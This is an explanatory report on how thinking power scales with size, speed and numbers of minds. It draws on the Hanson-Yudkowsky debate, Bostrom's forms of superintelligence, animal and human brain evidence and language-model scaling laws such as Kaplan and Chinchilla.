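# How intelligence scales with size, speed and number of minds, and what this implies for AI progress

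## Size, speed and numbers as three ways to add thinking power

Thinking power can be increased by making minds larger, running them faster, or adding more of them. Nobody can yet enlarge a working human brain or speed up its neurons, so a society that wants more research hires more researchers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can choose how to divide the computing power they buy among all three. Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much capability each one adds and whether one can substitute for another, which are questions about brains and institutions as much as about computers.

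The size of a mind is the number of processing elements in it: neurons and synapses in a brain, parameters in an artificial network. Clock speed is the number of steps a mind of a given design carries out per second. It matters most on problems of great serial depth, which have many steps that each need the result of the one before. Because it matters whether minds working at the same time communicate, this report distinguishes copies, which are runs of the same model that do not communicate, from teams, which are individuals, human or artificial, that exchange information as they work. Quality is how well a mind's design uses its resources, regardless of how many it has; two chess programs on identical computers can differ enormously in strength. Returns are the extra capability gained from one more unit of a resource.

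Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The parameters usually stay fixed when the network is later used. A language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. It rises when the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning or when someone runs the model several times on the same question.

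### Sixteen times the computing power

Suppose a laboratory has a network working on a problem and then receives sixteen times as much computing power. It could run a network sixteen times as large at the same speed, run the original network sixteen times as fast if the hardware permits, or run sixteen copies of the original in parallel. All three options use the same amount of computation per hour, not counting the computation needed to train the larger network first.

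How much the laboratory gains from size, speed or copies depends on the job. If a calculation has 1,600 steps, each depending on the one before, and the old network completes 100 steps an hour, it needs sixteen hours. A network sixteen times as fast needs one hour. Sixteen copies still need sixteen hours because they cannot work on different steps at the same time. A larger network also needs sixteen hours if it follows the same steps, though it may find a shorter method. If the job is to sort 1,600 unrelated documents, sixteen copies can divide the work and finish in an hour, as the faster network would. If the job requires an idea that the old network cannot represent, neither speed nor copies will help, but a larger or better-designed network might succeed.

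Many real problems lie in between, because the old network sometimes solves them. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, sixteen independent attempts have about a 56% chance of at least one success. This helps only if someone can pick out the right answer, and the gain shrinks if the copies all make the same mistakes. The fast network could make sixteen attempts one after another in the same time, and learn from each one before starting the next.

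### Hanson's population of machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson came to the subject through growth theory. In September 1998 Hanson announced, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a model of an economy in which machines can replace human workers instead of only helping them. One such machine would be an emulation, a computer simulation of the connections between the neurons of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do any mental task that the brain could do. The paper itself, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production equation:

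Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is total output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. Hanson then writes labour as a sum, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to substitute for it. The machine population grows as fast as needed to meet the demand for labour.

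Hanson sets the three exponents at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year and the price of computers halves every two years. The price therefore falls by about 29% over twelve months, which is equivalent to the continuously compounded rate of about 35% a year used in the formula. Before machines can do human work, output grows at (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or 4.3% a year, and doubles every 16 years. Once they can, human population growth is no longer included and labour's exponent is added to that of computers. Output then grows at (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or 45% a year, and doubles every 18 months. Growth is about ten times faster because factories can make workers at an ever lower price, and these workers don't have to be cleverer than people.

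In 2008 Hanson began a long argument about machine intelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later writing. Their main topic was whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about what a growth model may leave out. Hanson explained that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, how fast they think and how well trained they are. In such a model, sixteen copies of a worker count as the same amount of labour as one worker running at sixteen times the speed. Yudkowsky objected that having a hundred times as many people achieves far less than giving the original group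 a hundred times as many years.

### Yudkowsky's ranking

To Yudkowsky, an economy of copied human minds missed almost everything of interest. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave an informal ranking instead:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

On this view, someone with a fixed amount of computing power would use it to make minds larger, faster or better designed before making more of them. The formula does not rank size against speed.

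One argument for speed over numbers is that some work can't be divided. Software developers have a saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred people working for one year usually get less done than ten people working for ten years, even though the total person-years are the same. Similarly, a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

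Yudkowsky argues for size over numbers by imagining a processor split into ten parts with poor connections between them. The parts can do no better than the original on any problem, and they do considerably worse on many. He applies the same reasoning to brains. Ten times as many researchers, each with a brain one-fifth the size, would probably be no net gain, even though they would have twice as much brain tissue in total. Researchers with brains four times as large would probably be worth a good deal more, on many problems, than four times as many researchers. Yudkowsky admits to "considerable handwaving" here, and the processor argument doesn't fully carry over to brains. A network sixteen times as large has room for sixteen small networks side by side, so the best possible large network is at least as good as the sixteen. But training or evolution may not find a network close to the best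 possible one, and the processor argument doesn't show whether they would. It also doesn't show how much is lost by splitting, which depends on how much information the parts can exchange.

Quality ranks highest because better methods have often beaten better machines. The chess computer Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second and was rated around 2,700 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Yudkowsky compares it with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated 3,202 while performing 2.4 billion operations per second, about 500 points higher with a fifth of the arithmetic. In a stronger example, he argues that no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human, so a sound theory of returns must not imply that ten chimpanzees could replace a person.

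### What Hanson disputed

Hanson replied to the charge of neglect in a footnote to Yudkowsky's paper. He said that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean the modeller thinks it negligible. Modellers omit important factors because "it is usually impossible not to do so". Yudkowsky accepted the general point but argued that Hanson's omissions all made the model underestimate the speed of growth. He also conceded that his own account made only vague, qualitative predictions, with no figures to compare with Hanson's doubling times.

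Hanson also considered speed. In a 2008 post in the collected Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, he expected the fastest emulations to go to urgent projects such as designing better chips, and groups of fast emulations to form organisations and even cities that ran at their pace. He also expected people to try reorganising the emulated minds, but thought the easy improvements would soon run out and the rest would be very hard to find. In 2011, he argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances by many people, and that powerful new insights into the architecture of minds are rare. This is a substantive disagreement about the returns on quality, which more careful modelling would not resolve.

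Hanson attributes human dominance mainly to culture. He argues that language let people pass on what they learned, and once enough knowledge accumulated, the benefits became very large. If so, the gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects what connected minds can do together more than the power of one brain. Yudkowsky raises a version of this objection himself. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and they communicate far better, so any part of the human advantage that comes from population and writing can't be credited to better brains. The gain from sharing knowledge might also happen only once, since going from no shared knowledge to 1% could multiply a civilisation's output by more than going from 1% to 99%. He replies that chimpanzees with a perfect way to transfer skills between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, and that humans are unlikely to have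 crossed every such threshold already.

The underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on many cases of growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that all those cases involved human brains of ordinary size, speed and design, and that AI would make it possible to change all three.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities differently, by how a mind could far exceed the human level. The EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* define his three categories. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields.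 A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's illustration of pure speed. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom's scheme has no separate category for size. A larger network that grasps things a smaller one cannot would count as a gain in quality, so Bostrom's term "quality" covers both size and what Yudkowsky calls quality.

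Bostrom held that each of the three forms is especially good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could achieve the same things, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on them. *Superintelligence 5* also argues that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything, because a collective needs a task that divides into parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot deliver a single result as quickly. The one possible exception it considers is diversity, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches to a problem. A single fast mind could try different approaches at different times, but only if it were capable of them.

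Yudkowsky argues that quality is more than a great deal of speed. He grants that a person with enough paper and unlimited patience could carry out by hand the steps of any computer program, including a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. But someone unable to learn linear algebra would still not understand it at the end, he replies, because the understanding would be in the simulation on the paper.

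### What would count as evidence

We could test whether speed matters more than numbers by holding the total work fixed and changing only how it is divided, such as by comparing ten people working for ten years with a hundred working for one, or one long run of an AI model with many short ones. If output kept pace with headcount on problems that matter, Yudkowsky would be wrong to rank numbers lowest. To compare size with numbers, we would need to test a large network against many runs of a small one on the same budget, with a realistic way of choosing among the small network's answers. Brains are harder to use for this comparison because species that differ in brain size usually differ in brain design too.

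One can measure quality by improving a mind's design on fixed hardware and estimating how much more hardware the old design would need to match it. If a modest multiple is enough, computing power can be traded for quality at a known rate. If no amount is enough, the chimpanzee argument holds in its strong form. If Hanson's explanation of human dominance is right, people cut off from a large stock of shared knowledge should lose most of their advantage over other apes. Bostrom concluded the opposite from the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands, although even a small band inherits what earlier generations learned.

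Human institutions make it hard to rank size, speed and numbers in general. A sensible investor moves money from poor investments to better ones until the last dollar earns about the same everywhere, but a laboratory director has never been able to buy a researcher with a larger or faster brain, so the money has gone into hiring. Low returns on the latest recruit may therefore reflect how many people a field already has, and the first few colleagues to join a lone researcher could still add a great deal.

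## What brains show about size

Evidence on how much extra brain tissue adds to intelligence comes from comparing living species, fossils of human ancestors, and the test scores of people with different brain sizes. None of this evidence cleanly isolates the effect of size. Animals with larger brains also differ in brain design and usually have larger bodies, and some have more to learn from one another.

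### Mass, proportion and neurons

An elephant's brain weighs two to three times as much as a human's, and the brains of several whale species weigh four to six times as much, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel notes in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's both weigh about 400 grams. Brain mass alone is a poor guide to intelligence, so biologists have usually corrected it for body size, on the theory that a large body needs a lot of brain just to manage its skin and muscles.

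The ratio of brain mass to body mass isn't a reliable measure of intelligence either. Marmosets are small monkeys not known for high intelligence, yet their brains make up 2.7% of their body mass, against 2% in humans, according to BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015). The usual correction is the encephalization quotient, a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. Expected brain mass rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives quotients of 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen.

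The encephalization quotient ranks humans first but misranks other animals. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests, which Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) count against the measure in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. The ¾ power used to correct for body size may be much too steep. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the body's demands on the brain from primate species whose males are much larger than their females, and finds a power of about 0.27. At that power, an animal with twice the body mass needs about 21% more brain to do equally well, compared with 68% at the ¾ power.

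Neuron counts give yet another ranking. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory developed a method called the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei. Each cell has one nucleus, so researchers can stain the nuclei of neurons, count them in a few well-mixed samples, and calculate the total. Herculano-Houzel found that brain mass grows faster with neuron count in some kinds of animal than in others. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only ten or eleven times as heavy. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while a rodent brain of the same mass would have 12 billion. If whale brains follow the rodent pattern, one weighing 3.65 kilograms would have about 21 billion, fewer than the estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's.

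It also matters where the neurons are. Scientific American reports that elephants have 97% of theirs in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Researchers who study cognition therefore often count only the neurons in the cerebral cortex, or in the corresponding part of a bird's forebrain. But the human cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, and Magielse and colleagues review evidence that it also takes part in memory and decision-making.

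Birds rank much higher by neuron count than by brain mass, because their neurons are small and tightly packed. A blue-and-yellow macaw has 3.1 billion neurons, about as many as a squirrel monkey, according to AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiled counts for 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. Birds and mammals had about twenty times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile. The paper's reconstruction of the family tree contains only four major shifts in the relation between neuron count and body size in more than 300 million years: at the origins of birds, of mammals, of the group that includes parrots and crows, and of primates.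 Between those shifts, larger brains mostly followed the scaling pattern of their group.

### Tests on primates and birds

Deaner and colleagues had already shown that some primate species consistently outperform others across a broad range of laboratory tasks, and had derived a general score from the results. In 2007 they compared how well eight rival measures of brain size predicted that score. Overall brain size and the overall size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, predicted it best, according to Grand Valley State University. Deaner still thought some allowance for body size was necessary. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a summary of the work, he points out that men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and that without such an allowance elephants and whales would have to be cleverer than people.

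In the largest experiment of this kind, MacLean and colleagues (2014, *The evolution of self-control*) gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In one, an animal learned that food was always in a particular place, then watched someone move it. It failed if it searched the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then faced a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, much better than brain volume relative to body size. Among primates, a varied diet also predicted success, but social group size did not.

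Of the 36 species, 23 were primates and only seven were birds. The Asian elephant did not fit the pattern well, as The Gist's *Impulsive Animals* (2014) reports, and *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that the correlation with brain size reached significance only among monkeys and apes. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, therefore repeated the tube task with three species of crow: five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird. These were the ten best species once the new birds joined the old results:

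| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95.0% |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95.0% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |

Jackdaws did better than gorillas, though their brains are about a ninetieth the size. This doesn't show that jackdaws are as clever as gorillas, because the task measures only whether an animal can stop itself from reaching, and it is too easy to reveal differences between the best species. Experience also affects the score. Four of the seven bird species in the original study improved from trial to trial, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent surface is, whereas all the crows had met transparent objects before.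 But the comparison rules out absolute brain size as a general predictor across distant groups. Within birds, absolute brain volume still predicted performance, somewhat better than relative volume did.

Neuron counts might explain why brain size predicts ability within groups of animals but not between them. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison of primates and birds in which the number of neurons in the cortex, or its bird equivalent, accounted for self-control scores better than skull capacity did. The 2022 study's own results give less support to raw numbers. It pooled 49 experiments in which 672 animals of 33 species chose the larger of two quantities, and estimated how fine a difference each species could reliably detect. A species with a score of 0.2 can tell 10 items from 12, while one with a score of 0.5 can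 only tell 10 from 15. The density of neurons in the cortex was among the strongest predictors of these scores, but the number of neurons there was not, and the number in the cerebellum had no effect. Measured counts existed for only 12 of the species, so the ranking of predictors could easily change.

AI Impacts tried a rougher comparison, between birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons. It paired the macaw with the squirrel monkey, and the grey parrot with the owl monkey. The second pair has about half as many neurons as the first. It then gave 83 survey participants descriptions of how the four animals behave in the wild, without naming the animals. On balance, participants judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mainly because they use tools, and favoured neither birds nor primates. Lay opinions about four animals are weak evidence, but they fit the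 idea that quite different brain layouts can produce about the same intelligence from the same number of neurons.

### Whether a neuron count predicts behaviour

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied the idea to *Tyrannosaurus rex*, estimating that it had over 3 billion neurons, more than a baboon, according to Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile*. She inferred that large predatory dinosaurs shared important cognitive abilities with monkeys and apes. In 2024 palaeontologists and biologists published a critique, arguing that the estimate was too high and that even a correct count would be a poor guide to how the animal behaved. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* (2025), Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues considered Herculano-Houzel's view too reductive but also disputed the critics' claim that forebrain neuron counts would be largely uninformative. The critics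 replied in December 2025 in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues).

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that nobody can reliably estimate how many neurons a dinosaur had, since fossils don't show how much of the skull the brain filled or how densely its cells were packed. Both also accept that neuron counts correlate with cognition in living animals. They disagree about how reliably neuron counts indicate cognitive ability. Jensen and colleagues regard the number of forebrain neurons as the best brain-based indicator available. Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 papers cited for this view examined neuron counts directly, and that they know of only one study that combined measured counts with statistics that account for how species are related. That study, of how often wild birds invent new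 ways of feeding, found that both absolute and relative measures played a role.

Their other objection is that neuron counts largely follow body size. Body mass accounts for 78–82% of the variation in forebrain neurons across mammals, about 90% across primates and 60% across birds. If neurons were mainly for thinking, it would be odd for heavy animals to have so many. Caspar and colleagues go further and write that even humans have about as many as their body mass predicts. This is hard to reconcile with gorillas, which weigh at least as much as people but have an estimated 33 billion neurons to our 86 billion. A pattern can hold across animals from mice to elephants and still allow a threefold difference that matters a great deal.

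Caspar and colleagues also withdrew one of their own arguments. They had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater intelligence, until new counts from a minke whale suggested that earlier figures for whales were far too high. They find mixed evidence within species. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests, but neuron numbers did not predict performance in laboratory mice. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that more neurons tend to help, but the relationship is too noisy to estimate how much ability a doubling would add.

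### Why it matters that hominid brains grew

The hominids, the line from early upright apes to modern humans, offer a different kind of evidence because their brains grew a great deal in a few million years. Yudkowsky starts by noting that a human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could go to muscles or the immune system instead. Natural selection should shift energy towards whichever use most improves survival and reproduction, until a little more energy would do about equal good anywhere in the body.

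Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it does the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. Selection can then favor a smaller brain or one that uses the saved energy to think more. A smaller brain is better if the animal already outwits its prey and gains nothing from being cleverer. It is also better if extra neurons add little. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of effort, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If buns took no effort, ten meals would still take 55, so someone with 54 units couldn't make a tenth. Similarly, making one part of the brain more efficient doesn't help much if another part scales badly.

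Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have raised the value of additional brain tissue, much as cheaper electric light can lead people to spend more on lighting, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. He takes this history as evidence against models in which each equal step in intelligence needs several times more hardware than the last.

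Yudkowsky admits that this gives almost no numbers, and a simple model shows why. Let the net benefit of a brain with N neurons be

a · N^p − c · N

where a is the value of the thinking that a given number of neurons can do, c is the cost of feeding one neuron, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast returns diminish. The best size is then proportional to (a/c)^(1/(1−p)). If p is 0.5, a fourfold larger brain means that a/c doubled. If p is 0.8, a rise of about 32% is enough. Fossil skulls record the growth in N but not a, c or p. And p itself combines two things, how much cognition improves with neurons and how much reproduction improves with cognition.

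The model also exposes a gap in the argument. A lower c has exactly the same effect as a higher a, so brains could have grown because food became easier to get, with no change in their algorithms, or because cleverness became more useful once neighbours were clever too. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that extra neurons were still worth having as hominid brains grew.

### Birth and energy as limits

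Human brains may have stopped growing even though larger ones would still have been more intelligent. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, which would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a person would be a genius. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit is very tight, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. But that could be because more intelligence stopped producing more children; von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

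Food also limits how many neurons a brain can have. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in both rodents and primates, whatever the size of the cells. A human brain therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day. A modern human has about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with a brain like an orangutan's, and they need about 360 more kilocalories a day, which a great ape probably could not get from its diet. Apes may already spend up to eight hours a day foraging, according to Scientific American. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made the larger brain possible, because cooked food yields much more energy and takes less time to eat.

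Larger brains are also harder to wire. As a primate's cortex gains neurons, a smaller share of them send fibres to distant regions, and those fibres grow longer. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Large brains limit the need for long connections by dividing work among specialised areas whose neurons communicate mostly with each other. Some of what makes big brains look sophisticated may just compensate for long distances.

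The limits that birth and foraging set on brain size do not apply to computers, so the size at which human brains stopped growing is poor evidence of the size at which artificial networks would stop improving. But signals also take more time and energy to travel over long connections in computers.

### Two accounts of the gap between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between the two species to better algorithms, mainly because of how long the change took. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he expects that an early hominid's brain would have needed much less than the actual five million years or so if it only had to become four times larger.

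Herculano-Houzel's account may leave little about human intelligence for new algorithms to explain. The human brain has as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. It also has the usual ratio of other cells to neurons, the usual division of neurons between cortex and cerebellum, and the usual energy use per neuron. She suggests that our abilities may come simply from having the largest primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. She and a colleague estimate from skull volumes that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27–35 billion neurons, *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76–90 billion. The estimates are based on the usual primate relationship between brain size and number of neurons, so they aren't independent evidence that extinct hominids followed it.

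Her energy argument weakens Yudkowsky's argument from time. If hominids could not feed more neurons until they learned to cook, their brains would have grown slowly even if size was all that mattered. But her cell counts can't show that size was all that mattered, because two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired very differently. Magielse and colleagues accept that the human neocortex as a whole resembles a scaled-up primate neocortex, and look for specialisation at a finer level. They point to the outer parts of the cerebellum and their links with the frontal cortex, which appear to have expanded substantially in great apes and humans.

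No living species has a chimpanzee's brain design and 86 billion neurons, so we can't directly test whether size or design explains the gap between human and ape intelligence. Humans are the only living primates with anywhere near that many neurons, and in humans size and design changed together. The size account is simpler because it needs no uniquely human ingredient, and cell counts have removed several reasons people once had for believing in one. But the counts don't show how much of the gap a larger ape brain would close.

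### Culture as a one-time gain

Both accounts attribute the gap to the individual brain. If Hanson is right that humans dominate mainly because they accumulate knowledge, the gap exaggerates the returns on both size and algorithms. A species may also be able to make the gain from sharing knowledge only once. The full objection adds a second one-time threshold, the ability to handle abstractions such as algebra. A brain several times larger than ours could not gain language a second time, so it might improve on us much less than we improved on apes. The science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* takes this idea to its limit, with a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable.

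Yudkowsky finds the claim about abstraction weaker than the one about language. He argues that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so our species can hardly have reached the limit of abstract thought. On language, he asks why such large gains followed printing if speech and writing had already secured most of the benefit. This example doesn't settle the question, because printing could have raised output by spreading knowledge to more people without improving anyone's mind, which is Hanson's point.

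Some evidence helps separate the effect of brain size from that of accumulated knowledge. Monkeys and apes have no writing or science, yet the ones with larger brains did better on Deaner's tests, so some returns on brain size don't depend on human culture. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as living people, by Herculano-Houzel's estimate, but never built a steam engine, and neither did modern humans for most of their history. Most of the progress from stone tools to moon landings therefore happened while brain size was roughly constant, and came from accumulated knowledge. The objection is right that technology doesn't measure the returns on brain size. It doesn't show that a larger brain would gain little, because nobody has yet observed a brain larger than ours that could also draw on written knowledge.

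### Brain volume among people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, since everyone has the same basic brain design and nearly everyone has language. Yudkowsky (2013) puts the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in scores that brain size accounts for, which is about 9%. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 4.5 IQ points above average, on the usual scale where a standard deviation is 15 points.

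Even this could overstate the effect of brain tissue itself. Good nutrition in childhood, or resistance to parasites, might separately enlarge the brain and raise test scores. Comparing siblings who grew up together removes part of the problem, because they share much of their early environment. If the sibling with the larger brain also tended to score higher, differences between families could not be the whole explanation. But siblings can differ in illnesses and in many genes, so a correlation within families would not prove that larger brain volume causes higher scores.

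Magielse and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether general intelligence correlates with brain size at all. Caspar and colleagues describe a moderate link between intelligence and indirect measures of neuron number, with marked differences between the sexes. Differences in wiring may explain some of the variation in intelligence. Scientific American reports that a 2014 brain-imaging study by Emiliano Santarnecchi found higher IQs in people whose brain regions communicate through fewer intermediate regions.

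The range of human brain sizes is also too narrow to show what a large increase would do. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger than average is within normal variation and doesn't make a person superintelligent. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person, but his brain apparently wasn't even twice the usual size, so something other than volume must explain most of his output. A weak correlation between brain size and intelligence among people is compatible with a large gain from a brain four times the usual size.

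## What larger artificial networks gain

Researchers can build one artificial network design at many sizes, train every version the same way, and compare the results, which nobody can do with brains. They have done this repeatedly with language models since 2020. Larger networks reliably predict text better, but it is harder to say how much they improve at other tasks.

### Measuring a scaling law

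A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss falls as predictions improve, from 2.3 for a model that gives the right token a probability of 10% to 1.6 for one that gives it 20%.

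To find a scaling law, a team trains models of many sizes on various amounts of text and plots the loss against size, data and computation. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The team can then extend the line to forecast the loss of a model that it has the budget to train only once. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Given plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

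Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways. One was to fix nine budgets of computation and train models of different sizes on each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a larger model has to learn from less text if the budget stays the same. Very small models lack capacity and very large ones lack text. The loss therefore traces a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. Another of their methods fits one formula to all the runs:

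L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which is the sum of one part due to limited size and another due to limited data. The coefficients A and B set how large these two parts are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

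### Enlarging a network tenfold

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a network with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term 0.356, which gives a loss of 2.530. The formula gives these results for larger networks:

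| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.530 |
| Ten times larger, same data | 10 billion | 20 billion | 10× | 2.333 |
| Size and data both 3.2 times larger | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10× | 2.290 |
| Size and data both ten times larger | 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.131 |

Enlarging the network tenfold on the same data removes 28% of the reducible loss. Even an infinitely large network could not get its loss below 2.173 on that data, because the data term would not change. The network with ten times the parameters and ten times the text reaches a lower loss than that, but takes a hundred times as much compute to train as the original. With only ten times the compute, it is better to divide the increase between size and text.

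The formula adds the two terms as if the shortage of parameters and the shortage of text were independent. But in *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a further power before adding E. For models beyond the fitted range in both size and data, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's.

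### How the advice on size changed

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. They estimated that the best number of parameters rises with the 0.73 power of computation, and the best amount of training text with only the 0.27 power. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were two of the largest models of the next few years, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

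Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a network's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using the same amount of training computation as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tasks, with a quarter of the parameters. Under their rule, a network sixteen times as large also needs sixteen times as much text, and therefore 256 times as much training computation.

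Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Later work found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed out that Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works on. These make up much of a small network and very little of a large one, and Kaplan's networks were mostly small. When Pearce and Song left these parameters out of Hoffmann's formula and used Kaplan's range of sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the gap to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up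 at the start of training, and a failure to tune the training settings separately for each size.

Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents were rounded too much. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

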